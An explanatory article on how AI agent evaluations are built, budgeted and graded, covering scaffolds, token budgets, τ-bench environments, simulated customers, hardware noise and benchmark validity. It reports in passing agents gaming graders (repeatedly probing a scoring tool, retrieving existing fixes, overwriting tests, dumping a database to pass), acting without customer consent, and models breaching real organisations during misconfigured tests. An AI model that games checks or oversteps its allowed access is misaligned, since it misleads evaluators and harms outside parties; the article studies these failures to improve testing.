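For strong models on long tasks, the benefit of compaction seems to outweigh this risk. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing multi-step attacks. A tester using a scaffold without compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense for estimating what users can get from a model, but OpenAI also has an interest in having its models tested in a scaffold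 it built.

Compaction works within one run, but some scaffolds also store information for later runs. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory of past interactions, facts and procedures, and lists separate benchmarks for testing memory. If a scaffold carries memory from one benchmark task to the next, the order of the tasks can affect the score, unlike in a question-answer benchmark.

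### Retries, self-checks and extra agents

If the model writes a tool call that the scaffold cannot parse, a very simple scaffold ends the run. SWE-agent returned an error message and asked again until it got a valid call, then deleted all the error messages except the first. The model could also retry an edit that SWE-agent's linter rejected. More than half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs included at least one rejected edit. Without the linter, the score on the Lite subset was 15.0%. A new attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually working, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%.

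A scaffold can also give the task to several agents. In what Wolfe calls a manager set-up, a central agent calls specialised agents as if they were tools and combines their results. This keeps long searches out of the central agent's context, but the central agent sees only what the others report and can miss details they leave out. In a decentralised set-up, agents hand the task to each other, as when one agent sorts support requests and passes each to a specialist. Wolfe advises starting with one agent and adding others when the instructions have become bloated or the agent keeps choosing the wrong tool.

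### Varying five parts at once

Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time around a single best design, so their results cannot show how the parts affect each other. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five settings on four scientific tasks. Each task comes with a specialist model, a network that other researchers trained for that scientific purpose. The agent has to find the specialist among several models, prepare the data and write the code to run the specialist.

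The specialist is far better than a general language model at three of the tasks: estimating how far the light of galaxies has shifted towards red, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene) and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The fourth task is a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions. The specialist does worse on these than the agent's own model, so the agent should ignore it.

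The five settings, which Wiedmann and colleagues call axes, were:

- Information: nothing beyond the task, the name of the right specialist, instructions for loading and calling it, or a full recipe for the task.
- Reasoning: none, reasoning that the scaffold deletes after each step, or reasoning that stays in the context as in ReAct.
- Verification: no request to check the answer, a request, a request to report the evidence as well, or an instruction not to submit without a convincing check.
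- Budget: 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- Model: a small, medium or large model from the Qwen3.5 family.

This gives $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 432$ configurations per task. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each five times, for 8,640 runs in total. Follow-up experiments with other models and an extra tool brought the number of published trajectories to 18,240.

To compare tasks with different metrics, they calculated the share of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist that the agent closed:

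$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\mathcal{S} - \mathcal{B}}{\mathcal{R} - \mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the agent's score, $\mathcal{B}$ is the score of the language model without an agent, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the specialist's score. A value of 0 means no improvement on the model alone, and 1 means the agent matched the specialist. For promoters, the average is $(0.625 + 0.030)/(0.746 + 0.030) \approx 0.84$.

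| Task (metric) | Specialist $\mathcal{R}$ | Model alone $\mathcal{B}$ | Agent's mean score | Runs that submitted an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift ($R^2$) | 0.753 | −2.701 | −0.109 | 76% |
| Promoters (Matthews correlation) | 0.746 | −0.030 | 0.625 | 89% |
| RNA folding ($F_1$) | 0.735 | 0.000 | 0.628 | 62% |
| Astronomy questions (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.967 | 0.685 | 95% |

The formula gives a strange result for redshift. The agents closed 75% of the gap on average, but their mean $R^2$ was below 0, the score for always guessing the average redshift. That constant guess would close 78% of the gap, because the model alone does so badly. Wiedmann and colleagues partly deal with this by counting a run as a genuine attempt only if it clearly beats a trivial answer, which more than half of the completed redshift runs did not do.

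On the three tasks with a useful specialist, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the rest came from differences between configurations. Including failed attempts raised the share from repeated runs to about 61%. These percentages depend on which configurations the testers include, and more extreme settings would lower the share from repeated runs. Still, they make it hard to justify any conclusion from one run of one configuration.

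To rank the axes, Wiedmann and colleagues took the difference between the highest and lowest average $\mathcal{G}$ on each axis and divided it by the standard deviation between repeated runs:

| Axis | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

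Information had the largest effect on every task, but how much larger depends partly on the ranges tested. Information ranged from no help to a complete recipe, while the budget ranged only from 5 to 20 minutes. In the redshift task, almost the whole effect of information came from the recipe. Agents given the recipe had a mean $R^2$ of 0.753 at every budget, exactly the specialist's score. Without the complete recipe, the mean stayed below zero, even when the agent knew which specialist to use and how to call it. The result is strong evidence that a tester's instructions can matter more than the choice of model, but weaker evidence that information matters more than time in general.

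The effect of extra time also depended on the model. Going from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the small model's average $\mathcal{G}$ by 0.07 and raised the large model's by 0.03. Part of the small model's drop came from weak runs that submitted an answer only because they had more time, and it disappeared under the strictest comparison.

A scaffold can keep a model from using an ability it has. On the astronomy questions, a model alone answered 96.7% correctly, but agents built on the same models averaged 68.5% because 99.8% of the runs used the weaker specialist. The full recipe lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%.

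### Asking for a check and supplying one

Verification had the smallest average effect of the five axes, perhaps because the prompts did little to change how models checked their answers. Wiedmann and colleagues used another language model to describe the checking in each run. The share of runs in which the model compared its answer with a reference rose only from 19% with no request to verify to 22% with the strictest instruction. In about three quarters of the runs, the model checked only the format.

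Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two of the models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution whenever the agent called it. The share of runs with a reference-based check roughly tripled, regardless of the prompt. The average $\mathcal{G}$ rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the medium Qwen model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another developer. Calls to the new tool account for part of the change in behaviour, and no real user has a tool with access to the correct answer. An agent could also abuse the tool by trying answers until the score went up. The researchers flagged 4.4% of the runs for this, including some with up to 111 calls, and excluding those runs barely changed the averages.

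A realistic version would be a validation set, a batch of solved examples that the agent can test its method on. Wiedmann and colleagues did not try one, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain. The unit tests in the price example serve the same purpose, which may be one reason agents do comparatively well at programming.

The main grid covers one model family, four tasks in two fields and no run longer than 20 minutes. The ranking doesn't hold for every model. In Wiedmann and colleagues' follow-up with Claude Sonnet 5, budget had the largest effect on all three tasks, between 1.6 and 1.9, followed by information.

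### How budget changes a score

Tests of strong models often allow millions of tokens per task, which sounds extravagant for a model that writes a few hundred words at a time. Most of those tokens are input that the scaffold sends again and again. If the opening prompt has $p$ tokens and every step adds $k$ more, a run of $T$ steps without compaction processes

$$Tp + \frac{k\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $p = 2{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000$, five steps take 20,000 tokens and 200 steps take over 20 million. In Wiedmann and colleagues' RNA task, the large Qwen model read about 39 tokens for each one it wrote. Model providers charge less for repeated text, and this discount cut the bill for the Sonnet 5 runs by about 60%.

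Yang and colleagues doubted in 2024 that larger budgets would help much. SWE-agent's successful runs were short, with a median of 12 steps, and 93% of them ended before the $4 limit per task. For newer models, the evidence mostly suggests that larger budgets do help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount.

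AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this to other fields. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, tokens beyond the models' normal budget did not improve performance. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

Testers can use a large token budget for one long run or for several separate attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $n$ succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. Five attempts at 20% each give a 67% chance of at least one success. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and it doesn't help if the task is too long to complete in a single attempt. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion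 to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one cyber range, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Two other papers found little benefit from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used recorded runs to simulate lower token limits. For the two models examined, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on a cyber-defence test from $2.10 to $4.20 added 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9.

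These results conflict less with AISI's than they seem to. If gains are log-linear, doubling the budget brings only about 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase, and the DeepSeek interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement. But some of the disagreement is probably real, because a model that has already solved every task it can will only take longer to fail at the rest if given a bigger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* also describes sensitivity to budget as "far from uniform" even on a single benchmark.

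Some testers keep the token budget low on purpose. UK AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold when it estimates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Without the limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes all the models look weaker, but they stay comparable because the same limit applies to all of them. It also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For frontier models, the estimated horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

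## The environment and the task

The folder that holds `price.py` and its two tests is a very small but complete environment. The few symbols needed to describe it also work for a shop database, a desktop or a website.

### States, actions and observations

The state $e$ is everything in the environment that can affect what happens next, such as the contents of every file or database record. An action $a$ is something the system does there, such as running a command, and an observation $o$ is what the system sees as a result. The transition rule $P$ links the three:

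$$(e_t, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid e_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The system takes action number $t$ while the environment is in state $e_{t-1}$, and the rule gives the new state $e_t$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The sign $\sim$ means that the result may be partly random. Each run begins in the starting state $e_0$, and the first observation $o_1$ is usually the instruction $x$.

Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the new state depends only on the current state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. "Partially observable" means that an observation usually shows only part of the state. For example, an agent that lists a folder sees the names of the files but not their contents. The agent has to use some of its actions to gather information, and judge when it knows enough to make a change.

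Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied this scheme to customer service. The agent chats with a simulated customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to read and change a company's database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the state of such a task into two parts:

$$e = (e^{\text{db}}, e^{\text{user}})$$

The environment's state has two parts, the database and the customer's situation, which consists of the customer's private instruction and the conversation so far. The same tool call in the same state always has the same effect on the database, but a message to the customer has a random effect because a language model writes the reply. The agent sees neither part directly, and the customer cannot see the agent's tool calls.

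Tools can be treated as part of the system or part of the environment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes them in the environment, together with the database, while the notation $S = (M, C, U, B)$ includes them in the system. The two choices are compatible if $U$ is the list of calls the system may make and $P$ determines what each call does.

### A customer asks to change a flight

The following task is invented and slightly simplified, but its rules come from τ-bench's airline domain. The time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024.

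| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting database | Reservation R7: one passenger in basic economy, New York to Seattle on 20 May at 06:00, booked today at 10:00 for $51 by credit card. A 13:00 flight on 20 May has basic economy seats at $60 |
| Policy | The agent may not change basic economy flights. It may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. It must describe each change and get an explicit yes before making it |
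| Tools | Look up a reservation, search for flights, change the flights in a reservation, cancel, book |
| Customer's instruction | Move to an afternoon flight on the same day. If that is impossible, agree to cancel and rebook. Stay in basic economy and pay with the same card |

The agent receives the policy and the descriptions of the tools. The instruction $x$ goes to the simulated customer, and the agent's first observation is the customer's opening message. Two runs might then go as follows:

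| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for the user ID and reservation number, which the customer gives | Same |
| 2 | Look up R7, which shows the cabin and the booking time | Same |
| 3 | Search for flights and find the one at 13:00 | Same |
| 4 | Explain that R7 cannot change, and offer to cancel it and book the later flight. The customer agrees | Offer to move R7 to the later flight for $9. The customer agrees |
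| 5 | Cancel R7 | Change the flight in R7. The tool reports success |
| 6 | Book the 13:00 flight as R8 | None |
| End state | R7 cancelled with a $51 refund; R8 booked for $60 | R7 holds the 13:00 flight, with $9 charged |

The customer ends up on the same plane at the same net price in both runs, but only run A follows the policy and produces the expected database. Nothing in run B alerts the agent to its mistake, because the tool for changing flights doesn't check the cabin. Other tools in τ-bench do enforce rules, for instance by returning an error when the agent enters a payment method the customer doesn't have. The designer therefore decides which rules the environment enforces and which the agent must follow on its own.

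An agent needs the written policy most when it can't guess the rules from common sense. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to what anyone would expect of a shop, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

The customer has to insist on basic economy because the policy would otherwise allow a second solution. A customer may pay for a higher cabin, and the agent may change economy flights, so upgrading and then changing the flight would also be legitimate but would produce a different end state. τ-bench accepts only one final database per task, so its designers had to rule out such alternatives. They ran draft tasks with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trajectories and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. Later audits still found errors in the tasks and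 their scoring. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have biased the tasks by using one agent to refine them.

Such a test measures the end state. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent claims in its last message.

### People are harder customers

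In 2024, a simulated customer cost only $0.23 per retail task, compared with $0.38 for the GPT-4o agent it talked to. But it adds a second language model to the environment, and the choice of that model affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and on 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is about three standard errors, although that estimate is rough because each average comes from only three runs.

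Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. They picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, from none to all five. The average success rate in those simulated runs was therefore 50%. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the differences were larger at some difficulty levels and went in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

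The first discrepancy is partly a selection effect, since some tasks fail five times through bad luck and a success rate can't fall below zero. Luck doesn't explain the second well. Retail tasks overall had a 67.8% success rate with the same simulated customer, so tasks chosen for a 60% rate should, if anything, do slightly better on a rerun.

The agent also did worse with some groups of people. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer cannot measure such a difference.

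For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more alike, and they tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where people would push back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation is an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. On their 100-point index of how closely simulators resemble human customers, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. A stronger model does not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. GPT-5 scored 72.4, while the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

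Giving a simulator less to invent can make it more reliable. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a mock phone and 30 tools for inspecting and changing its settings. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer looks it up. The simulator's error rate in this domain was 16%, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in retail. The domain also tests a new skill, guiding the customer, because the agent controls only the customer's account and has to talk the customer through any steps that involve the phone. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often this way than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

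### The main kinds of environment

| Environment | Benchmark | What the system sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Text printed by commands | Run commands, write programs, install software |
| Desktop | OSWorld 2.0 | The screen | Click and type in ordinary applications |
| Web | Online-Mind2Web | Pages of live websites | Click, select and type |
| Code repository | SWE-bench Pro | A description of the problem, the project's files, program output | Search and edit files, run code |
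| Game | ARC-AGI-3 | A grid of coloured cells | Choose from a few moves |
| Simulated customer | τ³-Bench | Messages or speech, tool results, company documents | Reply, look up and change records |

The same state can produce very different tests, depending on which observations and actions the designer allows. Yehudai and colleagues point out that the agent works through the user interface in OSWorld but uses code and function calls in AppWorld, another benchmark built around everyday apps. Deleting an email might take one function call in AppWorld, while an agent working through a user interface has to find the message on the screen and then click the right button.

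Web benchmarks differ in how realistic their websites are. The original Mind2Web uses recorded pages and compares each of the agent's clicks with the recorded one, so the site never reacts to a mistake. WebArena uses working copies of websites, which testers can restore after each run. Online-Mind2Web gives agents 300 tasks on live sites. This is the most realistic arrangement, but a site's owner can change the test by redesigning the site.

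SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and they often require edits to several files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken, so scores on the benchmark should be interpreted cautiously. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is unusual because it comes without instructions. The system has to play to find out what each move does and what the goal is, so exploration is the main part of the task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the scaffold.

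Sierra, which created τ-bench, released a new version called *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. It adds a banking domain with 698 documents. Some of the tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to discover some of the actions it can take. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, it still solved only 40%, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty.

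τ³-Bench also has a voice version, which makes the state harder to observe. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it can't identify the customer, and everything after that fails. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but 26% to 38% with background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Text agents reached about 54% without reasoning and 85% with it. By May 2026, according to Barres, voice agents had closed most of the gap to the text agents without reasoning.

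All these tests are expensive compared with question-answer benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from a public leaderboard, where the median run cost $22 for 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and $163 for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. This is one reason agentic benchmarks tend to be small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each attempted five times. With one attempt per task, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 5.3 points.

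### What the designer has to fix

Runs of the same task are comparable only if they start from the same state. If run A left its changes in the flight database, the next agent would find R7 already cancelled. τ-bench stores its databases in text files, so resetting them only requires reloading the files. For terminals and repositories, testers commonly use a container, a packaged set of files and software that starts in the same condition every time. It also fixes the software versions, so a library update cannot break a task between runs.

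The environment also needs a fixed clock. τ-bench's airline policy gives the agent a date and hour because some rules depend on them. With a real clock, the 24-hour limit on R7 would expire the next morning, and the actions in run A would then violate the policy.

Keeping such environments working takes effort even at large companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

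Testers also set up the same benchmark differently. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) allows 30 turns per conversation on τ²-bench. *MAD-OPD* (2026) allows 300 steps, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to play the customer, and runs a release with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks. A difference between their scores could come from any of these differences in setup.

Network access can turn a programming task into a search task. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, audited Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the successful ones the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the repositories' edit history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

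Tasks where Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix account for about 55 points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14 under Cursor's restrictions. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation, which the restrictions could affect too.

### The same agent on a bigger machine

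Hardware can affect the results of an agentic evaluation, because the agent's programs need memory and processing power. In a question-answer test, the speed of the computer that checks the answers makes no difference to the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest setting.

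The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's strictest setting guaranteed that amount but stopped the container the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs in this setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

Preventing crashes explains only part of the improvement. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, success rates varied only within noise, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that the limit had ruled out. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of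 data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory.

A tight resource limit favours methods that use few resources, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but they are different. The effect of the limit also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, five times the baseline RAM raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but didn't rigorously test other developers' models.

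These effects add to the random variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove the effect of a memory limit, which shifts every run in the same direction.

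Time limits can have a similar effect, because a slow connection to the model leaves the agent less time to work. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured this. It recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold seems sensible for moderate differences in hardware, but the 6-point effect shows it is too low for extreme ones.

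### Keeping actions inside the test

A network connection lets an agent affect computers outside the environment as well as look up answers. The scaffold in an agentic evaluation runs a destructive command before anyone grades the result, whereas in a question-answer test the command would only be a wrong answer. If the command reaches someone else's computer, resetting the environment doesn't undo the harm, because the designer can restore only the state they control.

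In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent can reach only what its environment connects it to, so these incidents were failures of test design, though they may also reveal something about the models' judgement. Partial observability adds to the danger because an agent that sees only a server's replies may be unable to tell whether the server is real or simulated.

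Instructing the agent to stay within the test is a weak safeguard. If nothing in the environment enforces a rule, the agent can break it with one wrong action, as happened with the basic economy rule in run B. Testers therefore need to block outside connections at the network level and open only those that a task requires.

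## Grading what the system did

After a run, the grader turns the end state or the trajectory into a score. It can't check the agent's actions against an answer key, because many sequences of actions can complete the same task. In the `price.py` example, the agent could have read the file before running the tests, or written the corrected line as `sum(prices) - sum(prices) * discount / 100`. A grader that required the original tool calls in the original order would fail both solutions. El Filali and Bedar list such rigid grading among the common causes of misleading agent scores.

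The grader also cannot rely on the agent's own claim of success, such as a statement that it has booked a flight. For a task that involves sending an email, El Filali and Bedar recommend checking the simulated mail server's log instead of asking the model.

### Comparing end states

τ-bench's grader multiplies two checks, each of which gives 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

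The first score is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second score is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much she would save with each of two options. The agent passes if the return of that bottle is the only change in the database and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64". The result doesn't otherwise depend on how the agent words its messages or how many records it looks up.

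This method doesn't check how the agent reached the end state. Suppose that in a third run of the flight example, the agent cancels R7 and books R8 without asking the customer. The database ends up the same as in run A, so the agent passes, although the policy requires an explicit yes before each change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. They accept this limitation because the grader is fast and objective.

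The opposite error is to fail an agent that solves the task in a way the designer didn't foresee. El Filali and Bedar mention a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem through a loophole in the airline's policy but failed the test. Whether that was a grading mistake depends on whether the airline would have welcomed the use of the loophole.

The grader also has to check the right part of the state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise also checking records that should stay the same. A grader that checks only for the new booking R8 would pass an agent that also cancelled another customer's flight. A correct check can stop working when a live website changes. OSWorld's graders find parts of a web page by their place in its code, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked after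 some sites changed.

### Running the code

For programming tasks, the end state is a changed program. There are too many correct programs to list, so graders run the program with unit tests. Each test calls one part of the program with a known input and checks the output. SWE-bench uses two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent, and the agent's patch must pass both. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the original code and must still pass afterward, to show that the patch broke nothing else.

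Unit tests miss any mistake they don't exercise. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails whenever only x has a gap, which is an ordinary case.

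Tests can also require things that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name crashes before the tests start. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

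Another method, fuzz testing, runs the agent's program and a reference program on many random inputs and compares the results. This covers more cases than a few handwritten tests if the inputs vary in the right way. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, so code that works for only one shape could pass. Some random inputs are also uninformative. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns 0 for every negative number, so a million negative inputs could not distinguish it from a program that always returns 0.

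### Matching text and asking a model

If the task is to find something out, the grader usually has to assess text. Requiring the whole answer to match a reference fails correct answers that are worded differently. Checking only whether the answer contains the reference passes wrong answers, such as "the refund is not 54.04" when the correct refund is 54.04. An agent can also pass this check by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

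A second model can judge what string matching can't, such as whether a research summary is complete or a reply is polite. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam could compare each response with a short reference answer, but a judge of a long report often has only a list of criteria, which leaves more room for bias. El Filali and Bedar describe judges' known tendencies to favour the first of two answers, longer or more confident answers, and answers from their own model family.

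Testers can reduce some of these biases, for example by showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. El Filali and Bedar also recommend asking for pass or fail instead of a score from 1 to 5, because people and models disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Letting the judge answer "unknown" makes it less likely to give an unfounded verdict. Testers still have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of cases. WebArena used a model as judge without reporting such a comparison, and the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

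### Reading the trajectory

A person or a model can also review the trajectory. This would catch the agent that changed the booking without permission, since the lack of permission isn't visible in the final database. A review can also reveal a faulty test. El Filali and Bedar suggest that if an agent fails a task in all of many runs, evaluators should suspect the task or the grader before concluding that the agent is incapable.

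Reviewing trajectories is slow, since one run can have hundreds of steps. It also brings back the problem of rigid grading, because a reviewer may mark down a sensible route for being unfamiliar. A good compromise is to grade the end state automatically and use the trajectory to look for rule violations, faulty tasks and shortcuts. Reviewers still have to read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, because an undeserved pass looks like any other pass in the results.

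### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a grade. A test has task validity if a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". It has outcome validity if the grade correctly indicates whether the agent did the task. Their introduction describes outcome validity in one direction only, as a result that truly indicates success, but their full definition makes it an equivalence. Together, the two conditions form a chain:

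$$\text{has the capability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{gets a positive grade}$$

Task validity means that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. This fails when a shortcut lets a system complete the task without the capability, or when a missing file stops a capable system from completing it. Outcome validity means that the grade correctly shows whether the task was completed. This fails when weak tests pass a wrong patch or overly specific tests fail a correct one. Both conditions are ideals, since a capable agent may still succeed in only some of its runs.

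τ-bench supplies Zhu and colleagues' best-known example. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket, apply the policy and refuse, so the expected database is the unchanged one. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so this agent scores 38%. That is more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o and, according to Zhu's slides for the conference talk, more than the 35% of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.

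Which condition this violates depends on whether "completing the task" means leaving the database alone or telling the customer why the change is impossible. Zhu and colleagues present it as a failure of task validity, because the empty agent has no knowledge of ticket rules. But the checklist items they cite for it are about outcome validity, and the customer did not get an answer. In either case, the grader should also check what the agent told the customer.

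Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has concrete checks for each of the two conditions and a third part on reporting. For task validity, developers should clear leftover data between runs, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and prove that each task is solvable by writing a program that solves it. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For reporting, developers should publish their code and data, state statistical uncertainty, and estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove.

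Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving any task |
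| KernelBench | Random inputs have fixed shapes and layouts | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

They report relative errors of up to 100%, which presumably means that an entire score can be spurious, as it is for the agent that does nothing. The table is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how inaccurate a typical published score is. No serious developer submits an agent that does nothing to a leaderboard, and a real agent earns at least some of its passes on the impossible tasks by correctly refusing them.

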